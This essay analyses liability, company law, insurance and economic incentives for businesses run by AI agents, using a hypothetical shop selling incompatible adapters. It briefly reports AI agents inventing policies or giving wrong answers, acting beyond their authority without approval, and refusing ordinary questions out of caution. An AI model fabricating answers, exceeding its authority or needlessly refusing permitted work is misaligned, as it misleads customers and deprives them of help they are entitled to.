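Developer liability helps customers only if there is a developer they can sue and collect from. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. SHOP might use one released by a university group with no money, or by a foreign company with no assets within a court's reach. The developer can't withdraw SHOP's copy or see how SHOP has altered it, and there may be no paid contract between them.

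The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption, because it describes software whose source code is openly shared, and some developers release only the trained model. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services may be acting commercially.

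Strict liability for developers could make free models more attractive to operators. If the price of a commercial model included the cost of compensating customers, a shop could save money by switching to a free one, and its customers would lose the solvent defendant the rule had given them. That is a reason to keep the operator liable as well, but not necessarily to exempt developers. For victims who can't collect because everyone liable is insolvent or no longer exists, the directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money. A scheme for defective products still wouldn't refund a $60 adapter.

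## Companies with no human in charge

SHOP's buyers usually have no claim against the AI's developer, so once the deadline for a chargeback has passed, they depend on SHOP's company, which owes them $120,000 but has only $55,000. The other $65,000 would have to come from the people behind the company, and company law normally protects those people from its debts. Some scholars think American law already permits a company with nobody behind it, and officials in Delaware and Argentina have drafted bills for new kinds of company that software would manage.

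### When courts make an owner pay

American states generally set no minimum capital for an ordinary company, so a person can lawfully run a busy shop through a company with very few assets.

Courts occasionally ignore the company and make the owner pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The tests vary by state, but a creditor generally has to show that the owner and the company were not really separate and that protecting the owner would lead to fraud or injustice. A creditor might show the lack of separation with evidence that the owner paid household bills from the company's account.

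Courts rarely hold an owner liable for a company's debts just because the company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this structure alone didn't make him personally liable. An operator who splits an AI-run business into thirty small companies could rely on the same reasoning.

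*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Robert Thompson, 1991) examined about 1,600 American decisions and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. That figure overstates a typical creditor's chances, because few people litigate a weak claim all the way to a published decision. Courts nearly always pierced the veil when they found misrepresentation, but usually the owner had misled a creditor about something like the company's finances, which is different from a chatbot making a mistake about a plug.

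AI may even make owners safer from personal liability. Careless bookkeeping is a classic reason for piercing the corporate veil, and an AI agent can keep separate accounts and write minutes at almost no cost. SHOP's owner would be at greater risk if the agent had access to the owner's personal bank account and moved money between it and the company's account.

Buyers have a better chance of recovering money that the owner took out. In most states, creditors can reclaim money that an insolvent company paid out if the company got nothing of similar value in return, even if nobody meant to cheat them. Suppose SHOP had $95,000 after the adapter sales and the owner withdrew $40,000 as profit. The company already owed $120,000, so the buyers could try to get the $40,000 back. If they succeeded, an equal split of the $95,000 would give each buyer $47.50 instead of $27.50.

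The owner may also owe money personally under a guarantee to SHOP's card acquirer, or under the FTC Act after ignoring warnings.

English courts pierce the veil even less often. Since *Prest v. Petrodel* (2013), they do so essentially only when someone uses a company to evade an existing legal duty. But a British company must have at least one human director. If directors kept trading when they should have known insolvency was unavoidable, a liquidator can ask a court to make them contribute. A director who had left everything to an AI agent would find it hard to show they had tried to limit the creditors' losses.

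### Bayern's company with no members

The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) are its members. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that an LLC could continue without any. The method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
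3. The person transfers the software and some money to the LLC.
4. The person resigns as a member.

The LLC is already a legal person, and the software that controls it does not become one. After the fourth step, no human has the power to overrule the software.

Many states have adopted a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement could let the company continue, because the statute lists the rules an agreement can't change and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. In a state that requires a member, two LLCs might be able to own each other.

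Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki warned that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, because that is where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Nobody can imprison software, and a company lets it trade and own property under the company's name. LoPucki also doubted that any government could ban them. States often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another state that wants its fees.

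The replies mostly concern whether the method would work. Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts wouldn't read the LLC statutes this way. Bayern responded in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that this objection misreads entity law and how judges interpret statutes, and that people had exaggerated the method's practical importance. No court appears to have decided the question. Bayern has the better argument on the statutory text alone, but a judge who faced unpaid customers and an LLC with no members would have strong reason to avoid his reading.

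Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) take a position close to Bayern's in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They repeat a claim from an essay Nay co-wrote in 2023, that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company "with no human at the helm". John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership behind Delaware's plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

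Banks are a practical obstacle. An American bank that opens an account for a company generally has to identify at least one individual who controls it, and card acquirers make similar checks. A company with no members could avoid both checks by trading only in stablecoins, but it would then lose most retail customers. Profit is another obstacle, because someone who resigns from the LLC gives up the right to its earnings. They could still be paid as a lender or a software supplier, but a court would probably look closely at the arrangement.

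A company with no members would leave SHOP's buyers worse off than an ordinary one. They could still sue it for the $55,000, but they would have no current owner to pursue for the rest.

### Running a business without a company

Owners get limited liability only if they form a company or a similar entity. Two American cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) show what can happen when they don't. A DAO runs a business through software on a blockchain, and holders of its digital tokens vote on important decisions.

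Ooki DAO ran a platform for leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies. Its founders had started the business in an LLC and then handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said they had promoted this move as a way to escape regulation. The agency sued Ooki DAO for offering this trading illegally. It delivered the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum, and the judge accepted that as valid. In June 2023 a federal court in California ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued, and ordered it to pay $643,542.

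Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so the judge heard only the CFTC's side. The judgment was against the DAO, not individual token holders. The two founders paid $250,000 in a separate settlement, in which the CFTC treated them as personally liable for the DAO's violations because they were members who had voted.

The ruling on Lido DAO is more important for investors. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms. Lido's side argued that it was not a legal entity that anyone could sue. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let most of the case proceed. He held that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido was a general partnership. People can form one by running a business together for profit, even if they don't intend to, and each general partner is personally liable for the partnership's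 debts.

The judge let the claim proceed against three of the firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the claim against the fourth because the complaint didn't allege enough involvement. The ruling was preliminary and didn't find any of the three liable.

The same rule would apply if SHOP's owner had typed a prompt, connected a bank account and never registered a company. The owner would be a sole proprietor and would owe the full $120,000. If two friends had set up SHOP together and shared the profits, each could owe all of it. So customers may have the strongest claim when an AI-run business was never registered, if they can find its owners and the owners have savings.

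### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. They would still have to obey Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws.

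Each AIC must have exactly one member. It dissolves if it has none, and one AIC can't be the member of another, so Bayern's method wouldn't work here. If the company loses its AI agent, the member must run the business until it appoints a new one, which it has to do within 30 days.

The draft would also change two rules that cause trouble for customers elsewhere. It makes the AI agent a legal agent of the AIC, whereas the Restatement treats software as an instrument. It also presumes that the AIC knows any fact its AI agent holds or can work out, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If SHOP were an AIC with the correct compatibility list in its system, it would struggle to claim that nobody knew the adapters didn't fit.

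#### Capital and the member's protection

The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and must add more as needed to keep it so. Among other things, the company must be able to pay its debts on time, have assets that exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and hold at least that minimum in cash. Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft doesn't include a suggested figure.

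While the AIC has adequate capital, the member cannot be held liable just because the AIC was its instrument or legal agent. The member loses this protection for anything the AIC does while it is short of capital. Even when the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or allowed business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Wilful" violations include those that the person "should have known" were of a prohibited kind.

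Suppose SHOP is an AIC with $55,000 and no other debts, and the minimum is $50,000. Each wrong sale adds a possible $60 refund to its liabilities. If its assets stay the same, the company falls below the minimum at the 84th wrong sale, when it owes $5,040. By the 2,000th, it owes $120,000, and the member must put in just over $115,000 to restore the minimum. Of that, $65,000 would cover the shortfall in buyers' refunds.

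The AIC's creditors can enforce this duty themselves, so the draft, read literally, makes the member fund the refunds. That is close to having no limited liability. But another clause protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" just because it is the member, and a court would have to reconcile the two. The capital duty is one good reason to doubt that the new company would give owners the intended protection. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether it would.

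The duty protects customers only as far as the member can pay. Inside the sandbox, the member must be an entity, such as an ordinary LLC, not a human being. It must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the later duty to top up capital covers only the AIC. If the member LLC had $5,000 left when the buyers sued, the total would rise to $60,000, or $30 each. The LLC's owners would have limited liability too.

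Other clauses would reduce what the buyers get. If someone sues the member for being the member, the AIC must generally repay the member's costs, which would come out of the same $55,000. The state's $1,000 annual tax has first priority if the company is insolvent. The draft allows the AIC to buy insurance for the member's liability but doesn't require any cover for customers.

#### Records, disclosure and shutdown

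The AI agent must document every action in a signed record, and the sandbox participant must keep its business records for at least two years after leaving the programme. Complete logs would help a buyer who closed the chat window without saving the answer. But the draft gives customers no direct right to see the logs, so a buyer would normally have to sue first.

Before dealing with a "counterparty", the AIC must disclose who is behind it, that the law limits their liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the business and when the trial will end. It must also explain how to complain. Anyone who goes ahead after receiving the disclosure agrees to bring any claim only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. That may be practical for a company that has lost $50,000 but not for someone trying to recover $60.

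Participants may test their products only with counterparties, and the draft's definition of "counterparty" excludes individuals, so SHOP couldn't sell adapters to consumers from inside the sandbox. AGENCY could take part if its clients were companies. The exclusion of individuals could be a drafting mistake, because the required disclosure mentions consumer protection complaints.

The official in charge could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had engaged in deceptive practices, broken a criminal law or acted outside its purpose. The participant could appeal to the committee that oversees the sandbox, but not to a court. Each trial must finish within 24 months, and the sandbox closes after 30.

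Records that participants give the state would be exempt from public-records requests. The committee must publish a final report, and prosecutors can still use the records, but a customer couldn't use a records request to learn how many complaints the state had received about an AIC. The exemption weakens the supporters' claim that the sandbox would make AI-run companies visible.

#### Status and the questions from Congress

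*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects it to be introduced in 2027. The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax and fees.

On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. The inquiry may not last long, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and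 Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government sent Congress a more ambitious bill in May 2026, as part of a plan to replace the country's 1972 companies law. It would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots could run and that wouldn't need human shareholders. President Javier Milei hopes it will attract AI businesses from abroad.

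Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would still require people to take part, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), which draws on legal analyses of the bill. Even the most autonomous version of such a company, modelled on a DAO, needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who sets up the company and has unlimited liability for its obligations "at formation". Where money-laundering rules apply, the company must also have a human compliance officer.

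The words "at formation" could decide what SHOP's buyers get. If the promoter is liable only for obligations from when the company was being set up, such as a deposit on a website, the promise doesn't cover the adapter refunds and the buyers still lose $65,000. If the promoter stays liable for later debts, the promoter owes the full shortfall, and customers would be better protected than under ordinary company law. President Milei's own description points to the first reading, since he promised AI companies "limited liability" in New York in September, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026).

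The latest reported stage in Congress is a Senate committee debate on 24 June, which was due to continue the following week. Minister Federico Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*).

### States that reject AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws change little for customers, because AI systems weren't legal persons in those states before.

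Missouri's *HB 1769*, a much broader bill, would as introduced void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director, officer or manager. The owner or user who employed the AI would be responsible for the harm it caused. If the harm was "significant", a court could hold parent companies or "key stakeholders" directly liable, for example if they had given a subsidiary too little capital in order to avoid paying damages.

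The last rule would have made it easier to hold the owner liable in a case like *Walkovszky*, but it might not help SHOP's buyers. They would have to show that the owner deliberately kept the company short of capital, and someone who set it up from a prompt and forgot about it may never have thought about capital. A court might also doubt that 2,000 losses of $60 amount to significant harm. The rule that makes the owner or user responsible might not help either, because the "owner" of the AI could simply be SHOP's company.

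### A named defendant or an empty shell

Supporters of AI companies argue that businesses will use autonomous agents regardless of the law, so customers are better off if each agent belongs to a registered company with capital and records. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say a legal form creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages, and that without one the activity will move offshore. Milei argues that regulators would also have a named structure to deal with. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the Delaware plan, told the committee that nobody is clearly accountable today when AI agents' transactions go wrong.

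Callahan's point is true of anonymous software that trades in cryptocurrency, but not of a shop like SHOP. Its buyers already know whom to sue but lack a defendant with enough money, so the new forms should be judged mainly on whether they supply one.

Critics mainly fear that people will keep the profits while an empty company takes the blame. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called Delaware's liability shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that Argentina's plan would create the gap in liability that company law is meant to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection has less force against Delaware's draft, where the company would be the legal person and the software would only manage it.

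Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, describes the liability shield as the incentive to join the sandbox. This is the competition for registrations that LoPucki warned about, though a state that only wanted fees would be unlikely to include a duty to add capital.

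The table shows who would owe SHOP's $65,000 shortfall under each arrangement. It assumes that the buyers didn't use chargebacks and, for Delaware, that the state has opened AICs to consumers, as it might after the trial.

| Arrangement | Who owes the $65,000 | Main weakness for the buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Normally nobody | Courts rarely reach an owner just because the company is poor |
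| No company | The owner, or each partner | The owner may be hard to find or have no savings |
| LLC with no members | Nobody | There is no current owner to pursue |
| Delaware AIC | The member, if courts enforce the capital duty literally | The member may itself be an LLC with little money |
| Argentine non-human corporation | The promoter, if liability covers later debts | It may cover only obligations at formation |

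On paper, the Delaware draft protects SHOP's buyers better than ordinary LLC law, which requires no minimum capital and gives owners no general duty to add any. The critics are right if the state sets a low minimum and accepts members with no lasting assets. Requiring a human guarantor or insurance that pays customers would solve most of that problem, but the June draft requires neither.

The kind of company makes little difference to AGENCY's client, because the contract limits the client's claim to $6,000. An AIC with $1 million in the bank could rely on that limit just as one with no money could.

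## How each rule changes what operators spend on oversight

SHOP's lack of money also affects whether the error happens. If the company has only $55,000 to lose, its owner has little reason to spend money preventing the other $65,000 of a $120,000 loss. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) presents an economic model of this situation. With a few numbers for SHOP, the model gives a rough idea of which rules would persuade an operator to pay for human review.

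### SHOP's choice

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that SHOP's agent makes the adapter error. For $2,500 a month, SHOP could hire a part-time reviewer to check the agent's product answers, which would cut the chance to 1%. These figures are illustrative.

The reviewer costs $2,500 a month and reduces the expected monthly harm to buyers from $6,000 (5% of $120,000) to $1,200. In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. That sum is $3,700 with review and $6,000 without, so SHOP should hire the reviewer.

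SHOP's owner does a different calculation, which counts only what an error would cost the company (its stake). Under strict liability, SHOP owes refunds whether or not anyone reviewed the answers. Review helps SHOP only by making an error four percentage points less likely, so it is worth buying if:

0.04 × stake > $2,500, which means a stake above $62,500

SHOP has $55,000 at stake, so review would save it only $2,200 a month. The owner is better off skipping the reviewer and risking the loss of the company.

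Under negligence, suppose courts treat review as the required care. If SHOP reviews the answers, it owes nothing even when an error gets through, so review removes the whole 5% risk of having to pay:

0.05 × stake > $2,500, which means a stake above $50,000

Review now saves SHOP $2,750 a month, so SHOP hires the reviewer. Shavell proves more generally that businesses in the model start to take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care lets them escape liability altogether. With assets below $50,000, SHOP would skip the reviewer under either rule.

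This advantage of negligence doesn't help SHOP's buyers much. Their best claim is for breach of warranty, and a seller owes that refund even if it was careful, so the $62,500 threshold applies. The $50,000 threshold applies where the law excuses a careful business, as California's defence for unintentional errors does, or where the claim is that AGENCY failed to take reasonable care.

Under negligence, customers also pay for the errors that review misses, which cost SHOP's buyers an average of $1,200 a month. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents.

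A company with few assets may also stay in business when it does more harm than good. Suppose SHOP makes $3,000 a month before paying for review or refunds. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $2,750 a month in claims, so it stays open without a reviewer while causing $6,000 of expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company has only $100 million of its own to lose.

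### If few buyers claim or courts misjudge care

The calculation assumes that every misled buyer files a claim. If only 30% do, SHOP's stake is $36,000 (600 buyers at $60 each). Review is then worth $1,440 a month to SHOP under strict liability and $1,800 under negligence, so SHOP won't pay $2,500 for it.

A company with millions in the bank wouldn't hire the reviewer either, because it would face the same $36,000 in claims. It would hire the reviewer only if at least 1,042 of the 2,000 buyers claimed under strict liability, or 834 under negligence. Larger awards could make up for missing claims. If the law tripled each award, 600 claims would come to $108,000, enough to make the rich company hire the reviewer under either rule. SHOP could still lose only $55,000, so it would hire the reviewer under negligence but not under strict liability.

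The calculation also assumes that courts can tell a careful operator from a careless one. Under negligence, SHOP gains only $250 a month by hiring the reviewer, so fairly small mistakes by courts could change its decision. If courts let off one careless operator in ten, skipping the reviewer costs SHOP $2,475 a month in expected claims, $25 less than the reviewer. SHOP also no longer gains by hiring the reviewer if courts wrongly blame careful operators half the time.

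Buyers may also have to prove that review would have prevented the error. In this example, review prevents four errors out of five. If a court asks only whether review would probably have caught the error, buyers can always meet that test, and the threshold stays at $50,000. But if the court can tell from SHOP's logs which errors a reviewer would have missed, SHOP pays only for the others. The threshold then returns to $62,500, and negligence has no advantage over strict liability.

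Anat Lior, a Drexel law professor, prefers strict liability for now because it is hard to say what a careful user of AI should have foreseen. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that Lior compares AI to a tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however careful the owner was. Lior expects negligence to make more sense once the industry has developed safety measures equivalent to seat belts and airbags. Lior's argument for strict liability is good when a company can pay for the harm it causes. With $120,000 at stake, SHOP would save $4,800 a month by hiring the reviewer, and no court would have to define careful use. The argument is weaker when a company has only $55,000.

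Shavell also simplifies by treating care as effort that doesn't use up the company's assets, but SHOP pays the reviewer with money that its creditors could otherwise have claimed. Accounting for this lowers the strict liability threshold only slightly, from $62,500 to $61,875.

### Caps, chargebacks, guarantees and capital rules

A liability cap has the same effect as a lack of assets. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that AGENCY's agent wastes a client's $50,000, and that a weekend check costing $500 a month cuts the chance to 1%. The check prevents $2,000 of expected harm a month. But with a $6,000 cap, it reduces AGENCY's expected liability by only $240 a month under strict liability or $300 under negligence, so AGENCY doesn't buy it. If the client negotiated a cap just over $12,500, about two years' fees, the check would be worth buying under either rule.

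Chargebacks get SHOP's buyers their money back, but if every buyer would have claimed anyway, chargebacks don't increase what SHOP can lose. The remaining $65,000 falls on the acquirer, which would save $2,600 a month (4% of $65,000) if SHOP hired the reviewer. That is slightly more than the reviewer costs, so the acquirer has reason to insist on review or even pay for it. But an acquirer with thousands of small sellers can't easily see how each one supervises its agent, and may prefer to hold back a reserve or drop the shop.

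Chargebacks may affect SHOP's own decision mainly by making it easier for buyers to claim. If the share of buyers who claim rises from 30% to 50%, SHOP's stake rises from $36,000 to the full $55,000.

A personal guarantee to the acquirer also puts the owner's money at risk. Under strict liability, SHOP would hire the reviewer once the guarantee exposed slightly more than $7,500 of the owner's savings. But if only 30% of buyers use chargebacks, the company can pay the $36,000 itself and the guarantee makes no difference.

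Minimum capital rules help only if the minimum is high enough. SHOP already has more than $50,000, so a $50,000 minimum wouldn't affect it. Delaware's draft duty to keep adding capital could do more. But if the member is an LLC with just $5,000, the duty raises the stake to $60,000, which makes review worth $2,400 a month, $100 less than it costs.

A $120,000 minimum would be enough, but it would shut out owners who could easily pay $3,700 a month to cover review and the remaining expected harm. Shavell makes the same objection with the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000.

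The table assumes that every buyer claims unless a row gives a different share, and that liability is strict in every row except the second. The monthly saving is how much review saves SHOP before subtracting the reviewer's pay.

| Rule or arrangement | SHOP's stake | Monthly saving from review | Does SHOP pay $2,500 for review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $55,000 | $2,200 | No |
| Negligence | $55,000 | $2,750 | Yes |
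| Only 30% of buyers claim | $36,000 | $1,440 | No |
| Chargebacks with no guarantee | $55,000 | $2,200 | No, unless the acquirer insists |
| Chargebacks and a $65,000 guarantee that the owner can pay | $120,000 | $4,800 | Yes |
| $50,000 minimum capital | $55,000 | $2,200 | No |
| Delaware's capital duty, with $5,000 behind the member | $60,000 | $2,400 | No |
| Only the developer is liable | $0 | $0 | No |

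### What the calculation leaves out

#### Fixes by the developer

If the developer had to pay for everything, SHOP would have no financial reason to check its agent. But a fix by the developer reaches every shop that uses the model. If 10,000 shops like SHOP use it, a fix that cuts the monthly chance of an error from 5% to 4% prevents $1,200 of expected harm per shop each month, or $12 million a month in total.

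The economic loss rule usually protects the developer from the buyers' claims, so its liability depends mainly on its contracts with the shops. If those contracts limit its liability to $4,800 per shop, the fix saves the developer at most $480,000 a month. Fear of lawsuits alone wouldn't persuade it to spend $1 million a month on the fix, although customers would gain twelve times that.

Developers sometimes act without a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested in 2021 that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a plug. After a public outcry, Amazon quickly released an update to block similar answers. A wrong answer about an adapter is unlikely to make the news, so it probably wouldn't create the same pressure.

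Better models also reduce the need for human review. If a fix cut SHOP's risk to 2%, a reviewer who cut it further to 1% would prevent only $1,200 of expected harm a month and would no longer be worth $2,500. A law requiring a person to check every answer could therefore become wasteful as models improve.

#### Owners who avoid finding out

Suppose an owner who reads complaints would stop the error after 500 sales. If the company has $55,000, reading them is worthwhile because it limits refunds to $30,000. But a company with $20,000 loses everything whether the error stops after 500 sales or 2,000. Its owner gains nothing by reading the complaints, and doing so would give the owner the knowledge that the FTC must prove before an individual has to pay. The owners of the poorest companies therefore have the most to gain from staying ignorant. Courts could remove this advantage by asking what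 the owner should have known.

#### Reputation

SHOP's owner would pay for review under strict liability if an error also cost the business more than $7,500 in future profit, which isn't much for a shop with 40,000 orders a month. In April 2025 a customer service chatbot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Haykel reports that many customers cancelled and that the company apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. SHOP may have less future profit to lose than Cursor, which depends on subscription renewals, because it sells a single adapter to people who may never come back and its owner could reopen under another name.

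#### Customers' own care

It makes more sense for the shop to check the manufacturer's compatibility list than for each buyer to check it before paying. If checking took a dollar's worth of each buyer's time, 40,000 buyers would spend $40,000 a month, sixteen times the cost of SHOP's reviewer.

AGENCY's client knows which products it has discontinued and can email AGENCY about them for free. Making AGENCY pay for every loss could leave the client with too little reason to do so. Courts can address this by reducing the client's award when it was partly at fault.

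#### Too much caution

Heavy liability can also make operators too careful. If all 2,000 buyers could claim three times their loss and the company could pay, it would spend up to $14,400 a month to prevent $4,800 of expected harm. Shavell notes that even ordinary strict liability can make a business too careful if it can pay in full and its owner strongly dislikes risk.

An agent could also avoid errors by refusing to answer questions about compatibility. If SHOP makes $10 on each adapter and refusals drive away 480 buyers a month, SHOP loses $4,800 in monthly profit, as much as the harm that review would prevent. Those buyers also lose the chance to get a correct answer, and the $4,800 doesn't include that loss.

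### The AI exclusions of 2026

Insurance could compensate SHOP's buyers, and the insurer could require oversight. But during 2026 many insurers prepared to exclude AI losses from their ordinary policies. Most of those policies hadn't mentioned AI, so they could cover losses it caused, which the industry calls "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that their standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

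Insurers worry especially about an AI system repeating the same error. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that approves a whole run of defective products and causes thousands of identical claims at once. SHOP's 2,000 adapter sales are a smaller case of the same problem.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard general business liability forms that most American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Verisk's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The other two remove only part of this cover.

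Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. A filing record isn't the same as a customer's policy, so this count doesn't establish the headline's "thousands" of policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. Douglas cites a report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is still under silent policies.

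The new exclusions would make little difference to SHOP's buyers, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a $60 refund for an unsuitable adapter. They would matter if the agent recommended an adapter that burned down a house.

AGENCY's client has more reason to worry about changes to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses that clients suffer from poor professional work. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies too. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". His warning is reasonable, even though brokers have an interest in keeping cover easy to sell. So many businesses now use generative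 AI for routine work that an insurer with a broad exclusion could dispute a large share of claims.

Insurance policies that don't mention AI carry risks too. According to a report covered in Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026), this omission could lead to disputed claims.

### The insurance now on offer

In August, Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reported that no admitted insurance product replaced the excluded cover. An admitted insurer is licensed by a state, and if it fails, a state guaranty fund usually pays at least some claims. Specialist insurers have since announced cover for AI agents, but not as admitted insurance.

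Cowbell, an insurer of small businesses, announced a standalone AI liability policy in November. It will be available from 1 January 2027, according to *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Cowbell will sell it on a non-admitted basis (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026), so a guaranty fund generally won't protect customers.

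The policy applies after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or giving inaccurate answers. It may cover the cost of investigating the incident, correcting the answers and notifying the people who received them. It may also reimburse money lost through unapproved transactions and cover some claims by other people.

It isn't clear whether the policy would pay for SHOP's refunds. The claims Insurance Journal lists involve discrimination, copyright and trademark infringement, injury and property damage. The list isn't complete, and the policy may also cover payments to consumers in regulatory proceedings where the law allows it.

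AGENCY is closer to Cowbell's examples. In one, a bookkeeping agent files tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients sue the firm over the penalties and interest. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured business owes, so AGENCY's $6,000 cap would limit the insurer's payment too.

### Why insurance without monitoring can weaken care

Suppose an insurer covers SHOP's whole $120,000 loss and charges only the expected cost of claims. The monthly premium is $6,000 without review and $1,200 with it. SHOP can cut its total monthly cost from $6,000 to $3,700 by hiring a reviewer, if the insurer can confirm that the reviewer is doing the job.

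If the insurer can't confirm whether SHOP has a reviewer, SHOP pays the same premium either way and saves $2,500 by not having one. The insurer expects this and charges $6,000. Shavell concludes that compulsory full insurance produces efficient care when insurers can observe it and no care when they can't. The second outcome can be worse than having no insurance, since under negligence an uninsured SHOP would have hired the reviewer to protect its $55,000.

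Insurers often leave part of each loss with the policyholder to encourage care. Under strict liability, that wouldn't be enough, because review would be worthwhile for SHOP only if it bore more than $62,500 of the loss, and it doesn't have that much money. So the insurer would have to check SHOP's precautions.

SHOP may not want insurance. Without insurance or review, it expects errors to cost it $2,750 a month under strict liability, while insurance and a reviewer would cost $3,700. More than half the premium would pay for losses that SHOP could otherwise leave to its customers. In Shavell's model, an owner who isn't worried about risk never buys insurance in this position, and a cautious owner buys it only if the company has enough assets. Companies with few assets are therefore the least likely to buy insurance, even though their customers need it most.

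A law or an acquirer could require insurance. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004) warns that such requirements may keep people with few assets out of a business. A monthly premium should exclude fewer of them than a $120,000 capital requirement.

#### How insurers check

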